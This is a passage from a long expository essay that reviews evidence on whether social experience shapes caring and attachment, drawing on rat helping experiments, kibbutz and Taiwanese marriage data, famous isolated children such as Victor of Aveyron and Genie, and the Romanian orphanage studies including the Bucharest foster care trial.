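A preference for a certain kind of mate is quite different from a value such as concern for others, for which the closest animal case is probably an experiment on helping. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a narrow plastic tube, whose door the free rat could push open. If it had not done so after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened the door halfway. The free rats took this test once a day for 12 days, or 13 if they had been fostered. They counted as openers if they opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

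All the free rats were white males of the Sprague-Dawley strain. Some of the trapped rats were Sprague-Dawleys too, and others were Long-Evans rats, which have black and white fur.

| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Sprague-Dawley rats | Long-Evans strangers | 4 of 16 |
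| A Long-Evans cagemate | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A Long-Evans cagemate for about two weeks, then a Sprague-Dawley | Long-Evans strangers | 8 of 12 |
| A Long-Evans foster family from birth | Long-Evans strangers | 5 of 8 |
| A Long-Evans foster family from birth | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 1 of 8 |

Sprague-Dawley rats helped strangers of their own strain about as readily as they helped a cagemate, but mostly left Long-Evans strangers trapped in a tube. This preference seems to depend on which rats they have lived with, rather than on an inborn loyalty to their own strain. After living with a single Long-Evans rat for about two weeks, well after weaning, most helped Long-Evans rats they had never met. Sprague-Dawley rats that had grown up in Long-Evans families mostly ignored trapped rats of their own strain. The one exception had spent time with another Sprague-Dawley pup after his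 eyes had opened.

The comparison between the two fostered groups is weak evidence, because a gap at least as large as 5 of 8 against 1 of 8 would turn up about 12% of the time even if the trapped rat's strain made no difference to fostered rats. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance, since 34 of 47 rats became openers when the strain was familiar, compared with 5 of 24 when it was not. Later research is more mixed. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found that four of seven studies reported effects of strain or familiarity. In one of them, adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not.

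A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what the rats were trying to do. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the rats wanted to end the trapped rat's distress, and argue that earlier experiments had ruled out a simple wish for company. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* nevertheless calls for more evidence connecting this behaviour with empathy. Even if the rats do feel empathy, living with a Long-Evans rat might make a rat care about Long-Evans rats, or it might just remove a fear that had kept it from approaching them. Rats that did not become openers spent less time near the tube and fought more with the other rat once it was out, which fits both explanations.

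The experiment is evidence that company affects which rats a rat helps. It doesn't show whether rats need company to help at all, because every rat in it had grown up with a mother and other pups.

### When familiarity prevents attraction

Familiarity does not always make another individual more attractive. Japanese quail prefer mates that look slightly different from the birds they grew up with, and in one experiment they preferred first cousins to both siblings and unrelated birds. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck suggested in 1891 that people who live together as small children tend not to find each other sexually attractive later. People cannot see genetic relatedness directly, but for most of history children who shared a home were usually siblings or other close relatives, so a mechanism that responded to living together would have prevented much inbreeding.

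It should also misfire when unrelated children grow up together, as they did in Israel's collective farms, the kibbutzim. Children there spent most of their time in small groups of about the same age. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher published an analysis of nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, although no rule prohibited such marriages, and none of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years.

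These figures don't show how many marriages between peers to expect without an aversion. Even in an ordinary town, few people would marry someone from their kindergarten class. A peer group contained only a few possible partners, all about the same age, while women often marry men a few years older. Young people also met many other possible partners during military service.

Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai challenged the explanation more directly in 2009. They interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups and found that many remembered being attracted to other members, and hardly any described an aversion. They argued that social pressures within these close groups did more than aversion to discourage relationships. Memories of teenage attraction may be unreliable after several decades, but if the interviews are roughly accurate, the kibbutz data cannot support a strong, automatic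 aversion, though a weaker effect remains possible.

Better evidence for some effect comes from Taiwan, where families used to adopt a young girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults, especially if the girl had arrived very young. The families arranged these marriages, so a lack of opportunity cannot explain the difference. Poor treatment of adopted girls might explain part of it.

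### From following a hen to having values

In most of these cases, a crude cue picks out a candidate and experience supplies the details. Cues such as a head, softness or a shared nursery describe a mother or sibling poorly, but in ordinary surroundings they nearly always lead to the right individual. When researchers substitute something else, the drive usually still operates, but on the wrong target. A gosling follows a pair of boots, a frightened monkey runs to a cloth-covered block of wood, and a finch sings to a female of the wrong species. Chicks have a partial safeguard, since their growing attraction to fowl-like things draws them away from a red box, but it would not steer them away from a polecat.

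In Steven Byrnes's account, human social drives become attached to other people through a combination of crude inborn signals and learning. If they do work this way, a person whose drives had settled on an unusual target might never notice that anything had gone wrong.

The timing follows no general rule across these cases. A chick can learn its target within an hour, a finch learns over weeks and may confirm its preference when it first courts, and Westermarck's effect would take years. The rats changed whom they helped after about two weeks with a new cagemate. The speed and apparent permanence of imprinting in geese therefore don't reliably generalize, even to other animals.

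Chicks and rats are a worse guide to humans. A baby takes months to form an attachment and usually forms several. People also make close friends at fifty, and some come to care about a religion or a country they had never heard of as children. Imprinting makes a chick want to be near a hen, but it doesn't make the chick care how the hen is doing. The rats may have cared how other animals were doing, but only if those animals resembled one they had lived with. A person can care about refugees on another continent whom they have never seen, heard or touched. People have to acquire such values through language, reasoning and the example of others, and chicks and rats have little or no ability to learn in these ways.

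## What do feral and isolated children show?

A few children have grown up with hardly any human company because somebody abandoned them or locked them away. Their cases look like the most direct test of whether children need upbringing to develop values. Doctors and psychologists kept careful notes on some of these cases for years, while others are little more than legends.

### Two famous cases with poor evidence

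Amala and Kamala are probably the best-known children said to have lived with animals, but their case should not count as evidence. Joseph Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage at Midnapore in India, claimed to have taken them from a wolves' den in 1920. He said they went about on all fours, ate raw meat and howled at night. In the 1950s the sociologist William Ogburn and the anthropologist Nirmal Bose looked for witnesses and could not confirm that the girls had come from a den. The French surgeon Serge Aroles later searched the archives and concluded that the story was a fraud. Singh had presented his diary as a daily record, but according to Aroles he wrote it after 1935, by which time both girls were dead. Aroles also found that the photographs said to show the girls were taken in 1937 and showed other children posing.

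Kaspar Hauser existed, but his account of his childhood is doubtful. He turned up in Nuremberg in 1828, aged about sixteen, and said he had lived alone in a dark cell for as long as he could remember. He soon spoke well and later wrote his memoirs. If his story were true, his recovery would be the most impressive on record. But the only evidence for the cell was his own word, and he could already write his name when he arrived. He could also walk, whereas children shut away from the sun for much less time developed rickets so severe that they barely could.

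### Victor and Madame Guérin

Hunters caught Victor of Aveyron in the woods of southern France in 1799, when he was about eleven or twelve. The physician Jean Itard then spent several years trying to educate him in Paris. Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806, combined in a modern edition as *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l'Aveyron* (2011), give more detail on what an isolated child cared about than almost anything written since.

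Nobody knows what Victor was like before he was alone. Local people had seen him running naked in the woods more than five years before his capture. Itard added two years for him to get used to that life, and estimated that he had been alone from the age of four or five. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel thought Victor closely resembled children with incurable mental disabilities at the Bicêtre hospital, and a research summary from EBSCO mentions modern speculation that he was autistic. His family might have abandoned him because he already behaved strangely.

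At first Victor seemed attached to nobody. A poor old man from Aveyron brought him to Paris and treated him like a son, but Victor showed no regret when they parted. He later became fond of Madame Guérin, who looked after him. Itard suspected self-interest, because how warmly Victor greeted her depended more on what he had gone without than on how long she had been away. Itard changed his mind after Victor ran away to a forest near Senlis and spent two weeks in police custody. When Madame Guérin came for him, Victor turned pale and briefly fainted, then shrieked with joy as she hugged him. The next morning Victor held out his arms to Itard, and when Itard stood still and looked cross, Victor hid under the blankets and cried.

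It is harder to tell whether Victor cared how Madame Guérin felt. One of his jobs was to lay the table. When her husband fell ill and went elsewhere to be nursed, Victor kept setting a place for him, although somebody removed it every day. He set it again on the day the husband died, and Madame Guérin was distraught. Victor sadly put the setting back in the cupboard and never laid it again. An online biography, *Victor of Aveyron*, describes this as apparent empathy. Itard was less sure, and thought Victor might have understood only that he had done something wrong. Still, Victor had not stopped when somebody removed the setting, only when he saw her distress.

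Itard also tested Victor's sense of justice. Victor used to take any food he liked, and punishment only made him sneakier. So Itard began taking food from him in return, sometimes snatching it and sometimes secretly emptying his pockets. The stealing stopped, but Itard realised that Victor might just be afraid of losing more food. He therefore picked a day when Victor had worked well for over two hours and was expecting a reward. He suddenly looked furious, scattered Victor's books and cards around the room, and dragged him towards a dark closet that had served as a punishment cell. Victor had never resisted when he deserved this punishment. Now he braced himself against the door frame, and when Itard tried to lift him, he bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted, and considered the bite proof that Victor could tell justice from injustice.

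The experiment was clever, though unkind, because Victor's earlier, deserved punishments provided a comparison. But Itard had used the closet mainly in Victor's first months in Paris, and Victor, now older and stronger, might have fought back whatever the reason for the punishment. He might also have been angry at losing an expected reward, as a dog might be. Even if he did think the punishment unfair, he was the one suffering it, and a person can be furious about injustice to himself without caring about injustice to others.

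Itard did not think that Victor had become unselfish. Victor liked to be useful and sometimes guessed what Madame Guérin wanted before she asked. After biting her in a rage, he would ask to kiss the place he had bitten. But Itard found him helpful only when it required no sacrifice, and thought that when he shared her sadness he was imitating it, as a baby cries when its mother does. Itard reasoned that nobody can pity a trouble they have neither known nor imagined, and Victor knew nothing of most human troubles. If Itard was right, Victor seemed indifferent partly because he did not understand what other people were going through.

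Victor's sexual development more closely parallels that of the finches and sheep that learned whom to court. At puberty he had violent desires but apparently no idea what they were for. He somewhat preferred women's company to men's, and would sit beside a woman and pinch her hands and knees, then push her away in frustration and try another. Itard blamed this on Victor never having been taught to tell women from men. Victor seems to have had a sexual drive without having learned whom to direct it at, though a developmental disability could also explain his behavior. Itard had also deliberately told him nothing about his desires, for fear that he would satisfy them in public.

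### Genie

The girl researchers called Genie was thirteen when social workers in Los Angeles found her in 1970. Since she was a toddler, her father had kept her tied up in a room and beaten her for making any noise. She became famous as a test of whether a child can learn a first language that late. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years, concluded that she learned many words but never mastered English grammar. In 1995, Peter Jones reexamined Curtiss's 1977 data and argued that Genie was still learning grammar at eighteen, when her circumstances changed for the worse. Nobody can say how much more she would have learned in a stable home.

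Genie became attached to some of the people who cared for her, including the psychologist David Rigler's family, with whom she lived for about four years. These attachments show that a child can still come to want particular people nearby at thirteen. There is much less evidence about whether she cared how those people were doing. She later lived in a series of foster homes, and harsh treatment in one of them set her back badly. As with Victor, her condition before the isolation is uncertain, because a doctor suspected a developmental disability when she was a baby.

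### Children who recovered

The sociologist Kingsley Davis described a girl called Anna in 1940 and, after her death, compared her with a girl called Isabelle. Their families had hidden both girls because they were illegitimate. Anna went through several temporary homes before she was six months old, and then lived in an attic-like room on her grandfather's farm. Her mother gave her little but cow's milk and just enough care to keep her alive. When the authorities removed her at nearly six, she could not walk or talk. She died of jaundice at ten, with the abilities of a child of about two and a half. By then she spoke in phrases, washed her hands, loved a doll and, according to her school's last report, tried to help other children.

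Until she was about six and a half, Isabelle spent most of her time in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. They communicated by gestures. When Isabelle came out, she was terrified of strangers, especially men, and specialists thought she would never learn to talk. With intensive training, she was putting sentences together about two months after her first attempts at speech. By eight and a half she had reached a normal level for her age, having covered about six years' learning in two. Davis (1947) reports in *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation* that at fourteen she took part in all school activities as normally as her classmates. Her case changed Davis's view that it was almost impossible for a child to become normal after a long early isolation.

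Identical twin boys in Czechoslovakia made the most complete recovery. *Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) describes how they lived mostly in children's homes, where they developed normally for at least their first eleven months, and then joined their father and his new wife. For the next five and a half years the couple kept them in an unheated closet and often in the cellar. Their stepmother beat them and forbade the other children to speak to them. When the authorities removed them at seven, they could barely walk, did not understand pictures and had mental ages of about three. They went to a foster mother shortly before their ninth birthday and formed deep bonds with her family. Their IQs rose from 80 and 72 at eight to 95 and 93 at eleven.

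The twins grew up to have skilled jobs, friends and a close relationship with their foster family. *Jarmila Koluchová* (Plháková, 2022), an obituary of the psychologist who followed them, adds that each has a stable family with children and grandchildren. Koluchová's daughter, who is still occasionally in touch with the twins, provided this information.

| Child | Age when isolation ended | Company during isolation | Outcome |
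|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | About 11 or 12 | Apparently none | Became affectionate but hardly spoke |
| Genie | 13 | Very little, much of it violent | Became attached to carers but had limited grammar |
| Anna | Nearly 6 | A mother who gave minimal care | Abilities of a child of about 2½ at age 10 |
| Isabelle | About 6½ | Her mother | Took part normally in school at 14 |
| Czech twins | 7 | Each other | Average IQ at 14; later had families |

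The children who recovered had all had a companion, and Koluchova thought the twins had borne their situation better than a single child would have. But these children had other advantages. A *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Koluchova's twins* (1976), asks whether the twins were protected by each other's company or by the reasonable care they had received in their first eighteen months. Isabelle had expert training that Anna never got. Anna may also have had an inborn disability, since her mother had an IQ of 50. Victor and Genie were much older than the others when they were rescued, so their cases are weak evidence about the effect of company.

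### Skuse's comparison

In a 1984 review of the known cases, the psychiatrist David Skuse concluded that even a dreadful early environment rarely destroys most human characteristics, though language may be an exception. Children without inborn abnormalities or severe malnutrition had good prospects once they moved to a better environment, although subtle social difficulties might remain.

Skuse also studied two sisters from a severely depriving home. Louise, who left at three and a half, largely recovered, while her younger sister Mary did poorly. Mary had spent less time there, so the length of the deprivation can't explain why she did worse, but something inborn might.

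His exception for inborn abnormalities makes the optimistic conclusion hard to test, though. Most of these children were never properly examined before their isolation, and a poor recovery is often the main reason to suspect that something was wrong from birth. Davis, for example, took Isabelle's success as a sign that Anna had been disabled from the start. If every poor recovery is explained this way, no case can show that isolation does permanent harm.

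### What this means for values

Apart from Itard, hardly anyone who studied these children tried to find out what they valued. The evidence that Anna cared about other children is a single sentence in a school report. It doesn't say what she did to help them, and she may have been copying the staff. The twins' marriages and friendships are only weak evidence of ordinary values, because selfish people also marry and make friends.

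The children's behaviour when they came out of isolation is also hard to interpret. Isabelle's hostility towards men could have been fear rather than a lack of concern for them. The twins had scars on their scalps from beatings, and they and Anna had been poorly fed for years. Brain injury or malnutrition could therefore explain some of the apparent effects of isolation.

The observers also had reasons to see what they saw. Itard believed that people have no innate ideas and owe their morality to society, so he hoped moral feelings would appear as Victor's education progressed. Koluchova had to help a court decide whether the twins' disabilities came from neglect or from birth. Neither seems to have been dishonest, and Itard's frankness about Victor's selfishness counts in his favour. But published cases are probably not typical, since psychologists may never see children who die in confinement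 and may not think those who recover quickly are worth an article.

These problems make it impossible to say how often isolated children develop normal values. They matter less for claims that something can never happen, because one good counterexample can refute such a claim. The twins had no affectionate adult from about eighteen months to seven years, yet they became deeply attached to a foster mother they met at eight. Affection for a parent therefore doesn't require a loving parent throughout early childhood. Some early company may still be necessary, since the twins had each other and had reasonable care in their first months.

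No case shows what would happen to a child without any company. Even Anna had several carers in her first months, and Victor may have had a family until he was four. A baby left entirely alone would die, so the strictest version of the claim that values need company will probably never be tested directly.

The recoveries do suggest that a child's companions need not teach the child very much. Isabelle's mother could not tell her about honesty or kindness, and neither twin knew more about the world than his brother. If such companions helped to preserve the children's capacity to care about people, they probably did so without teaching them much about what to value. Embryologists would call this kind of contribution permissive rather than instructive. The children could have learned most of their particular values after their rescue.

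## What happened to children raised in Romanian institutions?

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, the country's orphanages held many thousands of children whose parents had given them up, often in the first weeks of life. Unlike Victor of Aveyron, these children had other people around them all day, but few had a particular adult who looked after them. There were also enough of them for researchers to compare groups, which is impossible with isolated children like Victor.

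### Life in the institutions

Most of the children had too little food, very poor hygiene, and little individual care or stimulation, according to Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*. Infections killed many of them, and some estimates put the death rate at 40% each winter.

Staffing made lasting relationships very difficult. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke (2011) describe the usual pattern in children's institutions, not only Romanian ones. One caregiver looks after between 8 and 31 children. She may work 24 hours and then have three days off. The children may also move to a new group two or three times in their first few years. By 19 months, a child may have had 50 to 100 different caregivers.

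Babies in families normally become attached to particular people at seven to nine months, according to Nelson and colleagues. Descriptions of disturbed attachment in institutions date back to the 1940s, according to *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005). Zeanah (2012) reports on 95 young children in Bucharest institutions, whom researchers rated from 1 to 5 on how fully an attachment had developed. Every child in a comparison group from ordinary families got a 5, but only three of the 95 did. Eighteen of the 95 counted as securely attached under the standard classification, which is based on how a child reacts when a caregiver leaves the room and comes back. Only one of those eighteen had a fully developed attachment. Evidently, a toddler can calm down when a familiar nurse returns even if the toddler doesn't have much of a bond with her.

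These children saw adults and other children every day, so company alone does not seem to be enough for normal attachment. They probably needed somebody who kept coming back, although hunger and illness may also have contributed to their attachment problems.

### The children who went to Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study follows 165 Romanian children whom British families adopted in the early 1990s. They arrived aged between two weeks and 43 months. Most had spent nearly their whole lives in institutions, though 21 came straight from their own families. The comparison group also consists of adoptees, because adoption might have effects of its own. It includes 52 children born in Britain and placed with their adoptive families before they were six months old.

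Researchers assessed everyone at ages 6, 11 and 15, and between 22 and 25. They divided the Romanian children into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent more. Hardly any child could leave before the revolution, so a baby born in the autumn of 1989 might get out after a few months, while one born in 1987 had to wait more than two years. The two groups did not differ significantly in birthweight or in the few risk genes the researchers checked.

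At most ages, the children who had left before six months had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Many of those who had stayed longer had lasting problems of three kinds: autism-like symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and unusual readiness to approach strangers. These problems were already clear at age six. In their twenties, after two decades in stable and mostly prosperous families, those who had stayed longer still had them more often than the British adoptees did.

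The autism-like symptoms were a surprise, because autism is usually highly heritable and there is little evidence that anything after birth causes it. Twenty of the Romanian children met the clinical threshold on a standard interview at four or six. The researchers called the condition "quasi-autism", partly because these children were unusually keen to approach people and partly because they seemed to be improving. But the symptoms mostly persisted. In a later comparison with autistic people who had never lived in institutions, the two groups were fairly similar overall, although the adoptees' difficulties with social give-and-take were milder and tended to decline.

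The results for IQ were more encouraging. At ages 6 and 11, far more of the longer-deprived children than of the British adoptees had an IQ below 80, but this difference had disappeared by their twenties. This is good evidence that severe impairment became rare. Deprivation may still have lowered some people's IQs, since a cut-off at 80 doesn't distinguish a score of 85 from one of 105. The adult test was also shorter, with two parts instead of the four used at ages 11 and 15.

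Emotional problems, by contrast, emerged later. At six, worry and low mood were no more common among the longer-deprived children than in the other groups. They increased sharply after 15, and by their twenties the longer-deprived group had three to four times the rate of the other groups.

| In young adulthood | British adoptees | Romanian, under 6 months | Romanian, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
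| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications above GCSE, the exams taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| Rated their relationship with their parents as good | 50% | 61% | 68% |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the longer-deprived adoptees got on worse with their parents. We would expect them to have got on worse if a first year or two without a parent left people unable to form close relationships.

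Outcomes also varied widely between people who had started life in similar conditions. Of the 72 longer-deprived adoptees who took part as adults, 15 had none of these problems at any assessment, while 18 had at least one at every assessment. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues mention early evidence that genes contribute to resilience.

### Did later experience make a difference?

The late rise in emotional problems may be linked to trouble with peers in adolescence. In *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that trouble with peers reported at 15 predicted more anxiety and depression in adulthood, but only among participants who had spent more than six months in an institution. One explanation is that deprivation had made them more sensitive to rejection. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the researchers tested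 three kinds of bad experience and found this pattern for only one, with a p-value of 0.03.

The February 2026 analysis of the same study, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, examined professional help as well as bad experiences. By age 11, 44 of the 165 Romanian adoptees had received psychological therapy and 74 had received special support at school. Those who received more help improved more between 11 and their twenties in autism-like symptoms, attention, behaviour with strangers and IQ. Therapy was more closely linked to improvements in attention and behaviour with strangers, while school support was more closely linked to improvements in autism-like symptoms and IQ. Neither was linked to better mental health in adulthood.

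Professional help may not have caused these improvements. Children with the worst symptoms got the most help, and people with extreme scores usually score closer to average the next time, whether or not anybody helps them. Autism-like symptoms fell in the half of the sample that had more of them at 11 and rose slightly in the other half, which fits this explanation. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, children who had been through more bullying, family stress and other misfortunes also improved more in autism-like symptoms and attention, and those misfortunes are unlikely to have caused the improvement. The link with professional help remained after adjustment for misfortunes and length of deprivation, and much of it also held within the half with more symptoms. Help may therefore have done some good, but the study cannot show how much.

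### Going off with strangers

Disinhibited social engagement is probably the most distinctive result of institutional care. A child with it may climb onto a visitor's lap or leave a playground with somebody she has just met, without looking back to check where her mother is. Researchers measured it by asking parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, intruded on them, or seemed unaware of social boundaries. The adoptees who had been deprived for longer still had more of it in their twenties, although psychiatrists used to think that children grew out of it.

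An adopted boy can love his parents and still be ready to get into a stranger's car, so disinhibited behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a child has failed to become attached to anyone. Children who never seek or accept comfort have a different condition, called reactive attachment disorder, which tends to respond faster to a new family. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* contrasts the quick decline of such withdrawn behaviour among children in Bucharest foster homes with a slower decline in disinhibited behaviour, though it also cites a more recent study in which both declined.

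Disinhibited behaviour could start as an adjustment to having dozens of caregivers, because approaching every adult may be a sensible way to get attention in an orphanage. But an ordinary habit should fade once a child has parents who reliably respond, and in many adoptees the behaviour lasted for twenty years. Either the habit is unusually hard to unlearn when it forms so early, or these children missed some experience that normally teaches a baby to treat familiar people differently from strangers.

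### The Bucharest trial

The British study cannot show what would have happened to the same children if they had stayed in Romania. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, was designed to answer that kind of question. Its researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, leaving 136 with an average age of 22 months. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign 68 to foster families and 68 to "care as usual", which at first mostly meant staying where they were. They also recruited 72 children of similar age who had never lived in an institution.

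Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the project set up a network of 56 foster families. Its social workers encouraged foster parents to commit to the child as a parent would, not just provide food and a bed. The Romanian authorities took over the network when the children were four and a half.

Many people have questioned whether the trial was ethical, since it left half the children in institutions that the researchers had good reason to think were harmful. The 2026 analysis of the British study calls randomised trials with such children neither ethical nor feasible, because they would withhold help from a vulnerable group. In the trial's defence, hardly any of these foster homes would have existed without it, so no child lost a place through the draw. The authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and no child stayed in an institution solely because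 of the study. A lottery also seems a fair way to allocate scarce places. The defence is weaker if the researchers could have afforded more places by spending less on research.

By the age of 18, all but 13 of the children in the care-as-usual group had moved to some kind of family. The researchers still compared the original groups, because regrouping the children by where they ended up would have undone the randomisation. The trial therefore compares an early move to a good foster home with a later move or none, so it probably understates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

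*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports IQ tests of 95 of the participants at 18. Average IQ was 73.5 in the foster care group, 64.7 in the care-as-usual group and about 95 among those who had never lived in an institution. The researchers used a children's test because some participants scored too low for an adult one, so the exact scores are less reliable than the differences between groups.

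The benefit of foster care seems to have come partly from relationships. Children who had received better caregiving in early childhood had higher IQs at 18, and this accounted for about half of foster care's effect on IQ. Security of attachment at three and a half accounted for about 70%. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. But only the foster placements were assigned at random, so the links between relationships and IQ may not be causal. For example, a brighter toddler might both form a bond more easily and score higher on an IQ test fifteen years later.

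A 2023 synthesis, *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, combined 7,088 measurements from nearly twenty years. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, reducing symptoms by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. If symptoms were normally distributed, this would move a child from the middle of the group to about the 27th percentile. The effects on IQ and on disinhibited social engagement were both a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation. Anxiety and depression also fell a little, but there was no significant effect on ADHD symptoms. Most of the benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, whereas the gains from early educational programmes often fade.

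Caregivers provided all the ratings of attachment symptoms. Foster parents may describe their children more generously than orphanage staff do, which could have inflated some of the effects but cannot explain the difference in IQ.

### Relationships and daily life in adolescence

Foster care gave many children a bond they had lacked. At three and a half, children in the foster care group had more secure attachments than those in the care-as-usual group. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that secure attachments were more common among children placed in foster care before 24 months of age than among those placed later. But many children placed well after seven to nine months, the age when attachments usually form, still became attached, so attachment in humans does not have the short deadline that Lorenz claimed for geese.

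By age 16, the advantage of foster care was harder to detect. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 121 teenagers to make up stories from lists of words. One list suggested a story about a child who has to tell a parent about a maths test that went badly. Raters who did not know the teenagers' histories scored each story from 1 to 7, giving high scores to stories in which somebody notices the trouble, offers comfort and helps to put things right. Teenagers who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15, compared with 3.69 for those who had. The foster care group scored only 0.19 points higher than the care-as-usual group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, with fewer than 50 teenagers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

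Better care at ages 8 and 12 was associated with higher scores, while care at 2.5 and 3.5 had little association with them. Hare and colleagues suggest that children keep updating what they expect from other people. That is plausible, but the researchers measured care at the two younger ages from 90 minutes of video, and at the later ages from ratings by staff who had known the families for years. The later ratings may simply have been more accurate. The task also measures whether teenagers know how a supportive conversation goes, which is different from being close to anyone.

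The benefit is clearer for practical skills. In *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, 56% of the foster care group met the researchers' standard for doing well at age 12, compared with 23% of the care-as-usual group. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a new analysis of skills such as looking after oneself, communicating and getting on with people. At nearly 19, the foster care group functioned at the level of a typical 15.2-year-old, and the care-as-usual group at the level of a typical 12.5-year-old. Both were well behind participants who had never lived in an institution.

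### Why one study looks more hopeful about IQ

The British study found that low IQ had largely disappeared by adulthood, while the Bucharest foster children still had an average IQ in the seventies. Some of the gap comes from measurement, because the British study counted how many people scored below 80, while the Bucharest study compared averages on a longer test. But if the British adoptees had averaged 73.5, most of them would have scored below 80, so some of the gap must be real.

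The Bucharest children spent longer in institutions. They joined their foster families at an average age of almost 23 months, whereas the Romanian children in Britain had spent an average of about 12 months in deprivation. This can't be the whole explanation, because IQ also recovered in the British group that had spent more than six months in deprivation.

Their later homes differed too. Only one of the British adoptions broke down, and over 80% of the families were in skilled or professional occupations. In Bucharest, 57% of the foster care group had left their original foster family by the time they were 16 to 18. Those who had stayed were doing better in IQ, growth and mental health. Losing a family probably did some of the harm, because those who stayed and those who left had been similar at the start of the trial, though teenagers with more problems may also be more likely to lose a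 placement. British parents may also have picked babies who seemed alert and healthy, whereas the Bucharest children were those still in institutions in 2001.

Foster care in Bucharest reduced disinhibited behaviour, while much of it remained after adoption in Britain. These findings are compatible because the Bucharest trial compared foster children with children who had generally spent longer in institutions, whereas the British study compared adoptees with people who had never been deprived. A family can help a child a great deal without reversing all the effects of deprivation. Inattention persisted in both studies.

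### What the six-month threshold could mean

The British researchers divided their sample at six months because the risk of problems jumped among children who had stayed six to twelve months. According to Rizeq and colleagues, the risk did not rise further with longer stays. Because the children who left later had also been deprived for longer, the threshold could reflect either the amount of deprivation or its timing.

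The harm may depend on how much bad care a child receives. A baby might cope for a while, until the damage becomes more than a good home can repair. The difficulty is that children who stayed for three years should then have more problems than those who stayed for one. Possibly so many children died in the institutions that those who survived for three years were unusually tough, which would hide the extra harm.

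Timing could explain why the first few months did so little lasting harm. A baby who left at five months could still become attached to her adoptive mother at the usual age, while one who left at twelve months was already past that age. Timing could also explain why extra months made no difference, provided that whatever the children missed had to happen in the first year or so. Attachment itself is unlikely to be what they missed, since the Bucharest children could still form attachments at two.

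The Bucharest trial cannot test the six-month threshold, because its youngest foster child was almost seven months old when moved. Children who moved earlier usually did better, with no obvious age at which outcomes suddenly worsened. Each month of delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at age 18, so a child who moved at 12 months would on average score about eight points higher than one who moved at 22 months, though this estimate is imprecise (p = 0.05). At age 12, 79% of children who had moved before 20 months were doing well, compared with 46% of those who had moved later. For secure attachment, the dividing line was 24 months. The trial had fewer than 70 foster children, so these cutoffs probably reflect where it was convenient to split a small group more than any biological deadline.

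In the 2023 synthesis, the link between children's age when they moved and their later outcomes weakened as they grew up, and was no longer statistically significant overall by adolescence. A 2011 review by Zeanah, Gunnar and colleagues, who include researchers from both studies, found no significant long-term harm in most areas when institutional care was limited to the first four to six months of life. They found the evidence for sensitive periods after that age less convincing, and recommended moving children as early as possible.

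The Czech twins provide a rough test of the two explanations. Their deprivation began when they were about eighteen months old and lasted longer than any child in the British study spent in an institution, yet they recovered well. This fits the idea that deprivation in the first year or so does more harm than later deprivation, but having each other may also have helped the twins, and they are only one pair from one home.

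## Did early deprivation change what these children cared about?

Most outcomes measured in the Romanian studies are abilities or symptoms, which are weak evidence of whether deprivation affected the children's concern for others. The closest thing to a measure of that concern is a questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits, which researchers have used with both groups of Romanian children. It has 24 statements, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 72. Many of the statements are about guilt or other people's feelings, but some are about how hard the child works or how openly the child shows emotion.

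### Callousness in the Bucharest trial

In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (2015), Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues compared 95 children from the trial with 50 who had never lived in an institution, when the children were nearly 13. Those who had started life in institutions scored higher on callousness. Boys assigned to foster care scored lower than boys assigned to care as usual, but the researchers reported no such benefit for girls.

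Details in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of 22 studies by Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), make the benefit of foster care look less certain. With boys and girls combined, average scores did not differ significantly between foster care and care as usual, but children in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely to have extreme scores, defined as more than two standard deviations above the sample's average. Normally only two or three children in a hundred score that high, so the ratio probably depends on a few children, and reclassifying one or two could change it greatly.

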